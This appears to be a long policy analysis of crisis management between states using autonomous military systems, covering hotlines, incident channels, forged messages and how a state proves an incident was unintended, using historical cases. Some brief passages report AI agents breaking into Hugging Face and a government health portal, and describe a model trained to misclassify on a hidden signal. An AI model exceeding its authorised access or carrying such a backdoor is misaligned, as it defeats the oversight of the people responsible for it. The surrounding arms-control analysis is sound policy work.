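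The group first criticised a draft of Shugart's paper. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution then ran a scenario set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, and the United States had sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed aircraft and vessels in the area. Schneider divided the participants into groups and gave each a different assumption about which confidence-building measures were already in place. Each group worked out how the crisis might develop. Comparing their answers was meant to show whether earlier agreements would change the course of the crisis.

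Breaking Defense reports that participants in the exercise concluded the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused or broke them. Shugart told the outlet that the United States would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway, so it would give up little. He also said that a public declaration would put pressure on China, and that American systems would at least not add to the confusion. He concedes elsewhere that China might be more suspicious of rules that the United States had written first.

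The other main finding was that the measures may not work in a full crisis, because one or both governments may set them aside. Shugart adds that uncrewed systems could then have a steadying effect. A government can send a drone into danger, or shoot one down, to show determination without killing anyone, which he calls a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. The cancelled American strike after the loss of the Global Hawk in 2019 gives the idea some support.

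A drone that killed sailors would undo much of this steadying effect. The two findings also partly conflict. A zone that excluded every uncrewed system during a crisis would leave crewed ships to face each other, with more lives at risk. Shugart's idea of allowing only unarmed systems avoids this problem because it keeps machines a government can accept losing and removes those most likely to kill by mistake.

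A workshop of this kind can show how experienced people reason, but not how often a measure would fail. The participants that Founders Pledge lists include no Chinese officials, which matters for a finding about what China might do. Still, the conclusion is plausible, partly because either side could suspend the recommended measures at any time, except for a ban on placing nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. The option to suspend makes the rules easier to accept, but using it during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

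The study recommends agreeing rules in stages. The United States and allies that have joined the 2014 code would first declare that they apply the existing rules to their uncrewed systems. The United States would then seek small amendments with China through the 1998 consultative forum. A fuller agreement would come last, with shared radio frequencies, a promise not to blind navigation sensors, and a way to announce that a vehicle is no longer under control. In the strait, such an announcement could have saved lives if South's operators had noticed the interference in time. The announcement cannot depend only on the drone's own software, because a drone with a false position may report that everything is normal.

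### What states have agreed so far

As of early October 2026, no treaty deals specifically with encounters between autonomous military systems. The newer agreements on military AI have wider aims and are mostly political promises.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states promise to test their systems, train the people who use them and retain the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The last promise bears directly on containment, but the declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. By March 2024, according to Breaking Defense, representatives of more than 50 countries were meeting near Washington to discuss how to put the principles into practice.

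On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their two governments' ships and drones are the most likely to meet in the western Pacific, but the statement covers only one decision, at the top of the escalation ladder. It is also a political statement without verification, though that may matter less here than elsewhere. Horowitz and Scharre argued in 2021 that cheating on such a promise would do the other side relatively little harm, since states would probably make it only if it matched what they already did.

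In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and a separate resolution on AI in the military domain. These resolutions recommend action but do not bind governments. In late 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against another Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits also produce voluntary commitments. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present supported the final document, but the United States and China did not.

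The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, by contrast, is a treaty whose protocols bind the states that accept them. It has no protocol on autonomous weapons, but a group of government experts has been working on possible elements of one. The convention's review conference is due to consider the results in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The parties work by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol. The talks also concentrate on which weapons are lawful and how much human control they need in war. A protocol could require that a person be able to stop an armed drone, but two navies would still have to agree how far the drone should stay from a ship in peacetime.

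## Reaching the other government during an incident

Rules agreed in peacetime can shorten an automated exchange, but some exchanges will still happen. Each government then has to ask the other what it meant while its own officers are still sending conflicting reports. In the invented clash between North and South, the machines stop after 40 seconds and ministers meet within the hour. Governments set up crisis channels for that interval. A crisis channel is a standing line, with staff and procedures, through which two governments or militaries talk in an emergency.

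### What a crisis channel consists of

The equipment is the part most people picture, and it is the easiest to provide. A channel that works at three in the morning also needs:

- **Staff on duty** at both ends, who know which minister to wake and how.
- **Authority to answer.** Somebody on the shift must be free to confirm receipt and ask questions without waiting for a political decision.
- **Agreed message forms**, so that an officer fills in a time, a place and a type of system instead of composing diplomatic prose.
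- **Translators** who know the technical terms. "Automatic", "autonomous" and "out of control" describe different situations, and a loose translation could turn one into another.
- **Regular tests**, which keep the staff in practice and expose a broken connection before anyone needs it.

The line between Washington and Moscow had several of these features from the start. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours, and at one point Kennedy's advisers had to guess Soviet intentions from two contradictory letters. The idea of a direct link dated from at least 1958, and an American magazine had campaigned for it, but the crisis made both governments want one. As Steven Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines*, the United States proposed the link in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted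 on 5 April 1963, and the link began working on 30 August.

The line had no red telephone; it connected teletype machines, which send typed text over a wire. Each government wrote in its own language, and translators at the other end worked from the exact words. On a telephone, two leaders would have depended on interpreters working quickly, and either might have said something in anger that he could not take back. Advisers could also study a written message, and both sides kept the same record of it. Text was slower, but this mattered little when each decision took hours.

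Another advantage of text is that a typed message arrives whether or not the recipient wants to talk, whereas a telephone call fails if nobody picks up.

The 1963 memorandum required each government to keep the link running and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested it every hour, often by sending literary passages with no political meaning. A separate agreement in 1971 named some of the occasions for using the line. According to Miller's summary, these included giving notice of military activities, such as missile launches, that the other side might misunderstand. The two governments added a satellite link in 1978, fax machines by 1986 and email in 2008.

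### How leaders used the line in 1967 and 1973

Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they supported opposite sides and feared being drawn in. One of the messages was close to an incident notification. On 8 June, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, in what Israel called a mistake. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying toward the ship only to investigate. Soviet observers could see the aircraft but not their orders, so without the message Moscow would have had to guess their purpose. People made all the decisions, without AI or automated weapons.

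Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to complain that Israel was still fighting in Syria, although Johnson had told him otherwise, and to warn of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson decided he had to look tough and moved the American Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this point. The danger passed partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

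Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev used the line again in October 1973, to argue over ceasefire breaches in the next Arab-Israeli war. But the most alarming message, Brezhnev's warning that the Soviet Union might act alone, came through the Soviet ambassador, who read it to Henry Kissinger over the telephone. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces.

Miller gives two more examples of leaders using the line to threaten. Kissinger wrote that he helped draft a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow, and Jimmy Carter said he used the line to send his toughest message as president after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Speed has other drawbacks too. A direct exchange between leaders leaves out most of their own officials, some of whom may know that a claim is wrong. It can also remove vagueness that would have let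 one side back down without admitting it.

These cases support having duty staff send short factual messages in the first hour of an automated incident, and having leaders join once they have something accurate to say. Johnson's message about the Liberty worked because it was narrow and true, but his assurance about Syria failed because he was vouching for a third country's army.

### Why a call may go unanswered

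The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their leaders in April 1998. On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. American diplomats and officers tried to call their Chinese contacts but got no answer for hours. About half a day passed before the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, met a senior official at the foreign ministry. China held the crew for 11 days.

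The two defence ministries later added their own telephone link, but it did not help in February 2023. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. Its defence ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for talks. AI had no known part in either this dispute or the one in 2001, since people flew both aircraft in 2001 and ordered the shooting in 2023.

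The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes a January 2026 article in War on the Rocks by Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". In her explanation, the delay has little to do with anger. A junior officer who answers the phone gains nothing by being helpful, and might contradict a position his superiors adopt later.

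A government may also refuse a call, either to show displeasure, as China's statement on the balloon suggests, or to avoid admitting a fault before it knows the facts. Chinese officials have also objected to the idea of a hotline. In their view, the real problem is that American forces operate so close to China, and a reliable hotline would make it safer for those forces to continue. This objection is reasonable from China's side, though it would be weaker if Chinese machines had caused the incident.

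Neither silence led to fighting, which counts against the idea that a crisis channel is always necessary. But nobody was shooting while the Americans waited, and the balloon was already in the sea. In the strait, a frigate from South is within missile range of the destroyer, and its captain is asking for instructions. A reply that took half a day would come long after he had received them.

A partial remedy is for the two governments to agree in advance that duty staff will acknowledge every message within, say, five minutes, using a fixed phrase that commits their government to nothing. China's leadership would still control any substantive reply, and the other side would at least know that its message had reached a person. The agreement might fail in a bad enough crisis, but sending a fixed phrase is much easier for a junior officer than holding a conversation.

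### Lines that officers use every day

The American and Russian militaries had a more modest arrangement over Syria. From September 2015 both were flying combat missions there in support of different sides, and in October they agreed on flight-safety procedures and a telephone line between their headquarters. Officers used the line routinely to keep their aircraft apart, so a call was not alarming in itself, and no politician had to decide whether to take it. In April 2017, American officers called to warn the Russians stationed at a Syrian air base before American missiles struck it. Russia announced it was suspending the arrangement in protest, but the two militaries were soon using it again.

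Routine use can lead callers to depend on a familiar contact. On 17 September 2016, aircraft of the American-led coalition bombed Syrian government soldiers near Deir ez-Zor, mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. A Russian officer called the line to report the error. According to the American military's investigation, he chose to wait for his usual contact instead of telling the officer who answered, and the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes during the 27-minute delay. People had picked the targets, and investigators did not attribute the error to AI.

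The Russian officer probably trusted the person he knew. With an agreed format for reporting urgent errors, anyone on the shift could have taken down the message and acted on it, so there would have been no reason to wait. In the strait, a 27-minute delay would use up most of the time before South's ministers meet.

The line over Syria also had limits that more practice could not remove. It kept two air forces apart while both wanted to avoid each other, but it would have been much less useful if one government had decided to attack the other.

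### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) presents an American set of proposals by Melanie Sisson and a Chinese set by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. It appeared in September, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington. Both sets came from the Track II dialogue that also produced Sisson's model of an AI-powered crisis.

Sisson's main proposal is that only humans should have the authority to initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on nuclear command and control or on strategically important infrastructure. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications through which a government orders, uses or withholds nuclear weapons. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under a third party's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell which had happened.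 A government that suddenly loses contact with part of its nuclear force has to consider that missiles may follow, and it may have only minutes to decide how to respond.

Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both governments could agree to the same wording but allow very different degrees of autonomy.

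The weak point in Sisson's rule is the word "initiate". A person might approve an operation against an ordinary military network, and the program might then spend weeks moving from one computer to the next until it reached a nuclear system that nobody had named in the order. A better rule would also limit where the program may go after approval. That limit would be hard to follow because some satellites and links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An outsider also could not check that a person had given the order. The rule could still give a government that finds an intruder a specific breach to ask about, if the two sides can talk quickly.

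Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. In the case he has in mind, as the Straits Times describes it, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. The first government could use the hotline to say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

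"Still under investigation" is the most useful of these, because it will usually be the only honest one. In the first half hour, officers often cannot know whether software, jamming or a human order caused an incident. If the line is reserved for AI incidents, they must establish that AI was involved before they call, and they will call too late. Officers should therefore be able to use the line for any unexplained military act, and the specialists who can read a system's records should sit beside the ordinary duty staff.

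Neither government has endorsed the proposals, and each would have to decide who answers when the other makes contact during an incident. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department has formal responsibility for AI, while in the United States the work is divided among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

### What Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026

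The American and Chinese governments had been discussing an emergency channel for AI since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went into 2024 talks in Switzerland with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned to American export controls. The idea came up again in May 2026, after Anthropic, an American AI company, introduced Mythos, a model that officials on both sides saw as a powerful cyberweapon.

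On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion left out export controls on chips, which may have helped. The governments announced an agreement after Xi's visit ended on 25 September. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which match closely except in vocabulary and one date.

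| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text keeps "AI". The difference is mostly cosmetic, but an officer drafting an alert would still need one term with one meaning, because a newcomer could take "super intelligence" to mean that the channel covers only the most advanced models and not the software in a patrol boat.

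China's commerce ministry places the dialogue within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, under Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, and says they have already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start or what information the two sides would share.

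The announcement doesn't exclude military systems, but most of the evidence suggests that the channel is meant for runaway civilian AI. Finance and trade officials negotiated it, not defence ministries. In Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent's examples of future topics were autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Such agents had recently become a pressing concern. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

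Outside experts also think mainly of such cases. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably trigger a notification. Both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly.

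A channel of this kind could still be useful in a military crisis. If a civilian AI agent from one country entered the other's defence network, the second government might well suspect the first country's military. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote after the OpenAI incidents that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. But in a clash between a destroyer and a drone, the trade officials would have to pass the message to a defence ministry, and each transfer takes minutes.

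### What has happened since

Bessent was more specific before the next summit, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that the dialogue there would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. By late November, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open or who would staff it.

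Bessent instead described a new understanding on military AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that a person must take part in "any military decisions" made by SI, and that SI must not carry out "major military actions" on its own. The first commitment is broader and would forbid a ship's gun from firing automatically at an approaching missile, which neither navy is likely to accept. The second would probably not cover the exchange in the strait at all, since 40 seconds of defensive fire is hardly a major military action until people start to retaliate for it.

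The evidence for the understanding is Bessent's own account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi had said much the same in September. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

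A duty officer could not cite this understanding in a message to the other side, because there is no agreed text. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written version would be a modest improvement.

### CATALINK

Most hotlines connect two governments. Miller lists more than a dozen, including lines between China and Japan, India and Pakistan, and Greece and Turkey. A clash in a crowded strait could also involve an ally's ship or a third country's drone, and calls on separate lines could leave each government with a different account of what happened. The equipment may also fail when leaders need it most. Miller cites the strategist Desmond Ball, who warned in 1991 that the Washington-Moscow line could not survive a nuclear exchange.

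CATALINK is a proposal by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, for a more durable network that many states could join. Simple, rugged terminals would send encrypted messages over several independent routes, so that a message could get through when satellites or cables fail. The designers want to publish the hardware and software designs so that governments that distrust one another could inspect the same equipment for hidden access, rather than rely on a sealed device supplied by one of them.

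Each new member of a shared network adds a terminal to guard, and a government might speak less frankly if it feared that others were listening, so the system would need private exchanges as well as messages to all members. CATALINK also addresses only the equipment. In 2001 and 2023 the Americans could have reached China if Chinese officials had wanted to talk, and a tougher terminal would have made no difference. People at the institute seem aware of this. Steve Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

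### Forged voices and text

AI has made it much easier to impersonate an official. In 2025 an impostor used it to imitate the voice and writing style of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to several people, including three foreign ministers. The attempt apparently failed, but in a crisis a forged threat or order to stand down could do harm by deceiving an officer for only a few minutes. One strength of a daily military line was that the officers using it came to know each other's voices, but this now gives less protection against impostors.

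The main technical remedy is a digital signature. The sender's device combines the message with a secret key to produce a code, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes a single word, the check fails. The two governments must exchange public keys beforehand, preferably in person, and keep their secret keys in secure devices. Each message also needs a number and a time, or an attacker could record a genuine message such as "our forces are holding fire" and send it again the next day.

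The recipient can partly protect itself by calling back on a number already on file, or by asking for confirmation through the embassy or the defence attaché. This takes minutes, while a signature check takes less than a second, so staff could check every signature and call back only when a message asks for something dangerous to undo, such as switching off air defences.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with the right key sent the message. The sender may have stolen the key or sent text that no minister approved, and the contents may be false. Miller warns that a government can use a genuine hotline to deceive. Signatures do help when a government sends an awkward message and later calls it a forgery, because the recipient has kept the signed message as proof.

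### A first message from North

Suppose that the first shot in the strait came at 14:00, and that North's duty officer has a rough account from the destroyer's captain by 14:20. He could send this:

> This is message 1, sent at 14:22 from North's naval duty officer to South's. Please confirm receipt. At 14:00 our destroyer's defensive gun, operating on automatic, fired at an object in the air that its software had classified as a missile. One of your uncrewed patrol boats then fired rockets at the destroyer and killed six of our sailors. The gun fired on the boat and sank it. We have not confirmed what the object was or why it approached, and we do not know whether a person ordered your boat to fire. At 14:15 the captain took the gun off automatic, and an officer must now approve each shot. The destroyer is moving slowly west, away from your frigate, and we reserve the right to defend it.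 Please keep aircraft and vessels at least 10 kilometres from the destroyer, and tell us whether any of your systems in the area can still fire without an order. We will write again at 14:45, even if we have nothing new.

The message gives South a reason to doubt its own initial report of an unprovoked shot at an unarmed drone, without asking it to accept North's version. It also protects people on both sides. South may want to send a helicopter to search the wreckage, and the crew needs to know whether an automatic gun is still scanning for aircraft.

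North's captain might object to the third paragraph, because it tells South that his ship is now slower to defend itself. If he leaves the gun on automatic, the message must say so and give the distance at which the gun will engage. A false assurance could get the helicopter's crew killed, and South would have little reason to believe anything North sent afterwards.

The promise of a message at 14:45 gives South's ministers a reason to wait 23 minutes. North must send it on time, because the ministers could easily take a missed message as a sign that North is preparing to attack.

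The duty officer should also not write that South launched a missile, although his captain first reported one. He should not call the exchange an accident or blame the software, because nobody has examined the records and at 14:22 he does not have the evidence to show that the act was unintended. He cannot promise that every automatic system in the strait is off when he has heard from only one ship. He should not apologise, demand an apology or rule out a response, since those decisions belong to ministers who have not yet met.

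## Showing that an incident was unintended

In the strait example, North admitted in its 14:22 message how little anyone knew. Over the following hours, South's ministers will want to know whether somebody in North meant to fire. North may be able to answer truthfully that its software mistook a drone for a missile, but South will have good reason to doubt it.

### Why "the machine did it" is hard to believe

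A government that had planned the attack would also blame the software. It might want to sink a patrol boat or learn how quickly South's navy reacts, and the false explanation would carry little risk.

The destroyer's computers hold the evidence that could settle whether the incident was unintended. They recorded what the radar detected, how the software classified it, which settings the crew had chosen and who gave which orders. North will want to keep most of this secret, because South could learn from the same files how close a missile can come before the gun reacts. North also has the only copy and could change it before showing it to anyone.

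AI also makes it harder to show that an incident was unintended. After a human error, investigators can ask the officer what he thought he saw, but nobody can give a similar account of the unidentifiable model errors on Sisson's list. Kahn noted in *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* (2022) that it may be hard to tell whether an act was planned if the state using the system poorly understands it. Even an honest state might only be able to say "we don't know why it fired", which sounds evasive.

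Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with nuclear inspections. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, and experts on either side could check the reading. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate a model's inner workings into concepts people can follow, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

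### Which system, what fault, whose intention

"It was an accident" runs together answers to three questions:

- Which state's system acted?
- Did the system malfunction?
- Did anyone intend the result?

In the strait, nobody disputes whose gun fired. The gun worked as designed, but its software misclassified the target, so whether it malfunctioned is partly a matter of definition. Nobody in North intended to destroy an unarmed drone. In other cases, a hacker working for a third state might take control of a working weapon and use it deliberately, or a captain might order an attack and then blame a real fault that his engineers had found that morning.

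Investigators can often identify a weapon's owner within hours from wreckage and radar tracks, but engineers may take weeks to find a fault. Whether anyone intended the attack can remain in dispute for decades, partly because the question covers ministers, regional commanders and the crew. In an essay for the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, the Pakistani analysts Riaz Khokhar and Asma Khalid distinguish an accidental launch, caused by a technical error, from an unauthorised one, made without political approval by people with access to the weapon. A minister can truthfully deny ordering an attack that a captain carried out on purpose. The attacked country would also want different remedies in the two cases, because engineers can repair a faulty gun, but a disobedient captain raises doubts about who controls the rest of the fleet.

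### A worked calculation

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change somebody's belief:

P(accident | evidence) = P(evidence | accident) × P(accident) ÷ P(evidence)

P(evidence) is the chance of seeing this evidence at all, whether an accident or an attack produced it.

All the figures in this example are invented. Before hearing from North, South's advisers put the chance of an accident at 30%. They think 95% of states that had an accident would claim one, but so would 80% of attackers. They also think 70% of states that had an accident would stand down similar systems and open their logs, compared with 10% of attackers. The table applies these figures to 1,000 imaginary incidents, on the assumption that every state that takes both steps also claims an accident.

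| What South observes | Accidents | Attacks | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The state claims an accident | 285 | 560 | 34% |
| The state stands systems down and opens its logs | 210 | 70 | 75% |
| The state claims an accident but does not take these steps | 75 | 490 | 13% |

Claiming that an incident was unintended does little on its own to convince South, because attackers make the claim almost as often as honest states do. Standing down and opening the logs is much more convincing because honest states do this seven times as often as attackers. The claim is still worth making, since South's belief that the incident was unintended would be about 10% if the state said nothing.

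The last row is a problem for honest governments. If most states that had accidents opened their logs, a state that had an accident but kept its logs closed to protect a military secret would look guilty.

The result also depends on the starting point. In a tense month, the advisers might start at 10%, and the same open logs would then raise their belief to only 44%. If attackers got better at faking, so that 30% of them could stand systems down and show convincing logs, the advisers would reach 50% from the original starting point instead of 75%. South can't look up any of these numbers, and its advisers would argue about all of them. The calculation mainly helps them ask how much harder a given step would be for an attacker than for an honest state.

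A 75% probability that the incident was unintended still leaves one chance in four that North attacked on purpose. South might be justified in waiting another day, but probably not in leaving its other patrol boats within range of the gun.

### The proposed proofs

Members of the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University have suggested ways to make an explanation more credible. Colin Kahl proposes a shared list of incident types and failure modes, with agreed definitions of terms such as "accidental" and "unauthorized". Sun Chenghao wants militaries to keep detailed error logs and wants crisis channels to include technical checks that distinguish a real failure from a hostile act. The table also lists an inquiry that the other side or a neutral body can join, and a visible stand-down of similar systems.

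| Proof | What it could show | Security cost | How a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident categories | What exactly the owner is claiming | Small, though the list hints at which failures each side fears | Choose the most excusable category |
| Error logs | What the system detected and did, and whether it had failed this way before | Reveals sensor range, settings and weaknesses | Edit the files, or release only helpful parts |
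| Joint or neutral inquiry | Whether separate records and witnesses agree | Exposes staff, sites and equipment on both sides | Clear the site, coach witnesses or delay access |
| Stand-down of the same type of system | That the owner accepts some military risk | Weakens defences and shows which units share the fault | Withdraw spare units, or leave software running that outsiders cannot see |

Categories such as "unauthorised" and "malfunction" help governments describe an incident more than they help prove it was unintended. They are useful because a government that calls an incident "unauthorised" on the first day will have to explain itself if it calls it a "malfunction" on the third.

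Logs are more useful if the owner commits to them before anything happens. A military could run each hour's records through a hash function, which turns a file into a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It could then deposit the codes with a neutral body. After an incident, it could release one hour of records, and the other side could check them against the deposited code without seeing the rest. This would rule out later editing, but not false entries made at the time by a crew planning an attack.

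Sun suggests regular reports on cases where a system's decisions differ sharply from what its operators expected, such as a drone that misidentifies a target. A record of the same error from six months earlier would be good evidence that an incident was unintended, since few attackers prepare that far ahead. But it would also show that the owner knew about the fault and kept the system in service, so the owner has a reason to hide it.

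Even if nobody can explain an error, engineers might be able to reproduce it by feeding the recorded signals back into the same model. If the model again classifies the drone as a missile, the result supports the owner's account. The test requires the exact version of the software, which the owner is unlikely to give to a rival, so a neutral laboratory would have to run the test. Reproducing the error would not prove that it was unintended, because a determined attacker could have trained the model to make that mistake when it received a particular signal.

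A stand-down is the quickest of these steps. It is also the hardest for an attacker to take, because an attacker probably needs its weapons for its next attack. But an innocent navy that fears retaliation may also refuse, because it needs its weapons to defend itself. A stand-down is convincing only if outsiders can see it, as when ships return to port.

In each of the three best-known cases in which a government had to persuade a rival that it had meant no harm, people had used or mishandled older automation, not AI.

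### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

The crew of the Vincennes, not its automated Aegis system, decided to fire. On 3 July, the Pentagon first announced that the cruiser had shot down an Iranian fighter. Later that day, Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, acknowledged that the plane was an airliner, and President Reagan expressed regret.

Crowe also said that the aircraft had been outside the civilian air corridor and descending toward the ship. In August the US Navy published an edited report of the investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Aegis had recorded the encounter automatically, and the tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily inside its corridor and transmitting a civilian code. The investigators concluded that crew members under stress had misread or misreported correct data, which counts against the claim in The Forge that Aegis was to blame.

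The logs made part of the American explanation more credible, because the Navy had published evidence against its own first account. They also showed that the errors in that account had favored the crew. A separate inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, also treated the shooting as a case of mistaken identity. It noted that the cruiser had sent many of its warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

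Iranian leaders continued to call the attack deliberate, and later events gave them further reason for suspicion. The US Navy decorated the cruiser's captain in 1990 for his period in command, and Crowe confirmed only in 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters when it fired. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in 1989. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died, without accepting legal liability.

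Belief that the shooting was an accident therefore cannot explain why it did not start a larger war. Iran was exhausted after nearly eight years of fighting Iraq. Some historians think the shooting hastened the ceasefire, because Iranian leaders took it as a sign that the United States was about to join the war openly. If they are right, Iran accepted the ceasefire partly because it did not believe the American explanation.

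### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and Iranian air defence crews were expecting an American counterattack. The crew that shot down the airliner used a Tor, a Russian-made vehicle whose radar finds and tracks targets automatically, but a person decided to launch.

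For three days, Iran blamed a technical fault in the aircraft. During that time, Canada's prime minister cited intelligence that a missile had hit it, and a video of the strike appeared online. On 11 January, Iran admitted that it had shot the aircraft down and blamed human error.

According to the Iranian investigation, the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign its radar, so it showed targets 107 degrees off their true direction. An aircraft climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from elsewhere. The operator took it for a cruise missile, could not reach his headquarters and fired without permission.

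Logs could confirm a claim as specific as a misaligned radar. But Iran did not give foreign investigators free access to the launcher, its records or its crew, and workers had cleared much of the crash site within days. Iran did send the aircraft's flight recorders to France, where experts read them in July 2020. This was a neutral check, but the recorders covered only what happened aboard the airliner, not what the missile operator saw or what orders he had.

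In Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, a government forensic team and an Ontario judge reached different conclusions about Iran's intentions. The team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack, though it blamed senior Iranian officials for recklessness and for leaving the airspace open. A month earlier, the judge had ruled in a civil case that the missile launches were probably intentional. Iran did not take part in the case, and the judge gave weight to the crew having fired twice.

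In December 2020 Iran offered $150,000 for each victim. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom wanted negotiated reparations instead, and took Iran to the International Court of Justice in July 2023.

The military crisis had eased before Iran admitted shooting down the airliner. Iran's missile attack on US forces had killed no Americans, and President Trump said on the day of the crash that Iran appeared to be standing down. The governments that then pressed Iran about the airliner had no plans for war with Iran. If most of the dead had been American, three days of denial might have done far more damage.

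### India's missile in Pakistan, 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile without a warhead crossed into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, injuring nobody. It was almost certainly a BrahMos, which follows a programmed route after launch and cannot self-destruct, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022). An inquiry blamed people for the launch, although the flight itself was automated.

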